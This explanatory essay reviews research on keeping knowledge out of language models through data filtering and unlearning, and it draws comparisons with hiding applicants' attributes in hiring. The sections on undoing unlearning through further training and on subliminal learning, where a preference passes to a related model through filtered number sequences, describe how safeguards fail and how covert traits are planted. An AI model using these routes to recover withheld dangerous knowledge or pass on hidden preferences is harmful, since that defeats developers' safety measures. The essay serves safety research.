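Developers of large language models sometimes try to withhold a whole subject from a model, such as the biology that might help someone make a weapon. This is broader than hiding one detail about a job applicant, such as their sex, but it raises the same worry that the remaining data contain enough clues to work out what is missing. How serious the worry is depends heavily on what the developer has removed.

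### Filtering and unlearning

Data filtering removes material on a subject from the training data before training a model. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned something. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) explains that retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data would achieve exact unlearning, but usually costs too much. Most unlearning methods try to get the result of filtering more cheaply.

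*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of removing knowledge from language models, sorts them into two families. Some change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for example by training it to do badly on the unwanted material. Others, including relatives of concept erasure, leave the weights alone and alter the model's input, activations or reasoning while it answers. This second family preserves the model's general abilities but may suppress an answer without removing the knowledge behind it.

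### Inferring a fact that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer a fact that its training data only imply. They gave five large cities meaningless labels, so that Paris became "City 50337", and trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about how far each labelled city was from other places. They used only places at least 2,000 km away and added some noise to the distances. No statement identified the city directly, but distances from three known places are generally enough to locate it.

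The models correctly named the labelled city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a typical food, they put a 57% probability on the correct dish, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives. The researchers didn't let the models reason step by step before answering.

The inference seems to have happened during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been trained on them, it essentially failed to make the inference. Checking how a model responds to a few suspicious documents in its prompt could therefore miss what it would learn by training on thousands.

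Results on other tasks were uneven. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write down the function if it was simple, such as adding 14, but struggled with more complex ones. In another task, the outputs came from two functions, and the data contained no label that a model could associate with what it learned. GPT-3.5 identified the right pair more often than a baseline did, but performed poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way, since that would require much more complex inferences. Today's models are far more capable, so that judgment needs new tests.

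The city task is also easier than it looks, because GPT-3.5 had already learned from its training data where Paris is and what people eat there. It lacked only the link between Paris and the label "City 50337". A model trained without any text about Paris could have learned the city's coordinates but not its food.

Training a model only on text written before a certain date gives some idea of what happens when the missing material doesn't follow from the rest. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that a model trained only on text up to 1913 needed 30% more bits per byte to encode later text than earlier text. Part of that increase must reflect changes in vocabulary and style, and a modern model also did worse on text from after its own cutoff. Still, the 1913 model clearly couldn't reconstruct the later text from what came before.

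Researchers don't yet know how much a model can infer from ordinary training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved.

### Filtering out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They wanted to keep the models from learning certain specialist biology, mostly about viruses, that researchers use as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

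They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 specialist documents. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more specialized text. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, and only 5% of that stage's documents were removed. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

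It was difficult to measure whether the models lacked this knowledge, because someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right on the standard multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second test, they had the models evaluate each answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options.

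The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. Filtering also lowered scores on multiple-choice questions, but not as much as the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training. The researchers found no loss of general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

Filtering also lasted much longer than suppression. Further training can typically undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted subjects. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many for a determined person, and suggest that good specialist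 data would be harder to obtain than computing power.

However, the filtered models could use the missing information when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly warns that a model trained without dangerous capabilities may acquire them through tools such as online search. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for the filtered models to use supplied information, but no combination of defences withstood every test.

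O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false documents about the subject to the training data. These often *raised* the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biological-sounding text exposed the models to the concepts enough for them to exploit hints in the questions, so the scores may overstate the models' knowledge.

### Larger models and imperfect filters

Filtering training data seems to become more effective as models grow, at least at the small sizes researchers have tested. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases in them.

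To predict medical text as well as the largest filtered models, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computing power if the filtering had deleted whole documents, and more than 7,000 times less if it had hidden words and phrases. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale, whereas it should have narrowed if the models had been inferring medicine from everything else they read. On questions from two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored around chance, while their scores on science outside biology and medicine were unaffected. Hiding medical words slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology.

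A linear probe on the filtered models' activations could still distinguish medical words from others almost as well as a probe on an unfiltered model's. But probes on the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford explain that the activations separate familiar material from unfamiliar material, so a probe can detect a subject even if the model has learned very little about it.

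Models can learn from fragments that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, trained on documents in English, picked up some basic French from short quotations. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. Filtering quickly became less effective at removing Spanish when even a small share of the Spanish stories stayed in the data.

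A filter that misses little will also remove a lot of useful material. Shilov and colleagues report that a biology classifier from O'Brien's team caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but these made up only 44% of the documents it flagged. An employer faces the same trade-off when deciding how many proxies to black out.

Shilov and colleagues propose reserving part of the model for the unwanted subject. During training, examples labelled with that subject can change only the reserved part, which the developer deletes at the end. Unlabelled examples can change the whole model, but those on the unwanted subject still mostly changed the reserved part. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

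### What unlearning leaves in the weights

A model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this date from a model, the model's weights should be no different, apart from chance variation in training, than if the true date had been 1949. In symbols, with $Y$ as the answer, $\theta$ as the trained weights and $U$ as the unlearning method, removal requires

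$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero only if the edited weights reveal nothing about the answer.

The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge. Someone who knows roughly what an organization is can rule out a medieval date but can't choose between 1948 and 1949. This restriction lets researchers distinguish information that remained in the weights from information the model inferred again.

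Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to sets of independent facts, such as the years of historical events. They then trained the model on some of the "forgotten" facts and tested it on the others. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so any improvement on the tested facts had to come from information already in the weights.

After further training, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same training, for all three unlearning methods. This result is for facts from the model's original training, with unlearning weak enough to leave its other abilities nearly intact. The 88% includes lucky guesses. If the original model got 60% of four-way questions right, a model that recovered 88% of that accuracy would get about 53%. Guessing alone would get 25%, so the recovered model would keep about 79% of the original model's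 advantage over guessing. Most of the information had therefore been hidden rather than removed.

The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had recently taught the model. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Recently added facts seem easier to remove, so tests on invented facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is. The recovery test can also miss information if a method hides each fact in a different way, so a low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the facts were removed.

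Later comparisons also favour filtering. Rathi and Radford found that their largest model needed 13 times as much further training to regain its medical ability after word-level filtering as after RMU, a leading unlearning method. After filtering that deleted whole documents, it needed only 1.5 times as much as after RMU. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, regaining the removed knowledge took 85 to 92 million tokens of further training after filtering and 13 million after RMU.

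Unlearning may also depend on a model's earlier training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) put copies of one model through six different training sequences and then made each unlearn a particular unsafe reply. That wording became less likely in all six copies, but a paraphrase became less likely in only two. A developer who doesn't know how a model was trained may therefore be unable to predict whether unlearning a reply will also make paraphrases of it less likely.

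Completely removing a fact from a model may not be enough if other facts imply it. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Ana is Ben's mother but leaves the facts that Ana is Carla's mother and that Ben and Carla have the same parents. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning requires that the target can't be deduced from the remaining facts, so the developer must also remove at least one of the other two. This is the nearest equivalent to removing proxies from an application, and it has the same drawback, since the developer may have wanted to keep the facts about Carla.

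Researchers have only recently begun to test systematically whether removed knowledge can be reconstructed from related knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that two common benchmarks do not test for this. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark with six forms of logical inference, including chains in which one fact implies a second and the second implies a third.

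### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a kind of transmission that doesn't depend on facts, which they called subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, the researchers instruct a model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than properly formatted numbers. They then train a second copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model names that animal more often than it otherwise would.

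*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect and found that it varied a lot. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a model told to favour Trump, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. But it named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after the corresponding training. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any preference.

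A simple classifier could barely tell whether numbers came from a model with a preference or were ordinary ones (AUC 0.53). By that measure, the data leaked almost nothing about the preference.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced the effect to the tokens at which the two models would make different predictions. When researchers ignored those tokens in training, the effect disappeared. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a preference can also pass through the scores that one model gives another model's answers. This happened in 17 of their 46 valid experiments, but they didn't detect it when they built the scoring model on a different base model. The numbers and scores therefore seem to pass the trait only to a closely related model. A human reader can't connect a list of numbers with owls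 the way anyone can learn to connect Arabic with a Moroccan background.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect was fragile. It depended on LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to a model's weights instead of all the weights. The effect grew and then shrank as they made the addition larger, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. In one of their strongest results for Qwen, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 9% to 50% when the question came with the same standard introduction as the training examples, but was only 13% without it.

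This makes accidental transmission less likely than the first results suggested, but doesn't rule it out. LoRA is common, and the successful reproduction also used it. Cloud and colleagues found some of their clearest effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) summarizes other follow-up work that also found the effect brittle.

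Other researchers have found this transmission in more realistic data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences can pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text despite heavy content filtering, though only two of five preferences passed strongly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in eight new tasks and offers a method that can detect and prevent it without harming task performance.

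Training data can also convey a trait through its meaning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it generally behave as if it lived in the 19th century. A human reader could at least see the connection in this case.

Subliminal learning might matter in recruitment if a software company trained a small screening model on a larger model's scores. If the two models were closely related, the small one might still acquire the larger one's preferences after names were removed from the résumés. But the traits in these experiments were mostly favourite animals and public figures, so it is an open question whether a preference for one group of applicants would pass between models in this way.

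### One attribute and many facts

A protected attribute is usually a single variable with many correlates, several of which appear in every application. Specialist knowledge consists of many facts, most of which may not be possible to infer from other facts. The table shows how well people or models recovered the missing information in several cases from hiring and language models.

| What was missing | What the rest implied | How much came back |
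|---|---|---|
| Sex of the name on an AI-written German résumé | Word choices gave hints | A classifier was right 64% to 88% of the time |
| Name of a labelled city | Distances fixed its location | Models named it 56% of the time |
| Medical knowledge, after filtering | Little of it | Exam scores stayed around chance |
| Facts from a model's original training, after unlearning | Almost nothing, by design | At least 88% of accuracy, because the facts were still in the weights |

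The labelled city is more like a protected attribute than like medicine, because it is one unknown with thousands of clues. The useful distinction is therefore whether the rest of the data determines the information. A single dangerous fact could be easy to infer, while a protected attribute would be impossible to infer if it had no proxies.

Good guesses can also preserve much of a hiring penalty without being enough to complete a long technical task. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers and a screening model can guess each applicant's sex with 90% confidence. By the earlier formula, 64% of an old penalty against women survives, since the guesses only need to be right on average. Now suppose a technical task requires 30 independent facts, and a filtered model can guess each one with 90% confidence. It has only about a 4% chance of getting all 30 right, and one mistake may make the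 whole task fail. This argument weakens if the user can check the model's answers or look up the facts it gets wrong.

The hiring trials are weak evidence about whether a language model can reconstruct a subject filtered out of its training data. A recruiter who guesses Haddad's origin from a Casablanca diploma already knows where Casablanca is and what such a diploma suggests. Anonymization hides only a value on one form, while filtering removes the background knowledge needed to guess it. How well a person guesses from skimming a résumé is also poor evidence of what a model can learn from billions of words.

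The trials are more useful for anticipating side effects. In France, two-thirds of the participating firms' hires came through channels that the trial didn't anonymize, and a filtered model that can search online has a similar gap in its protection. In Canada, heavy redaction may have removed information that reviewers needed. Something comparable happened when Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. But the model with only the medical words hidden distinguished the two better than an unfiltered model did, so filtering doesn't inevitably remove needed context.

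The goals also differ. A developer who filters out weapons-related biology wants to keep that knowledge out of the model, and can test directly whether it is there. An employer hides names to treat applicants fairly, but they may still be treated unfairly even when the recruiter doesn't know who they are.

Prejudice in a language model may also be harder to filter out than facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from training data has sometimes made models less resistant to prompts that elicit harmful behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can show without knowing anything precise. They haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, filtering would do little to reduce a tendency such as the penalty for African American English, because a model could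 learn it from many documents that never mention race or hiring.
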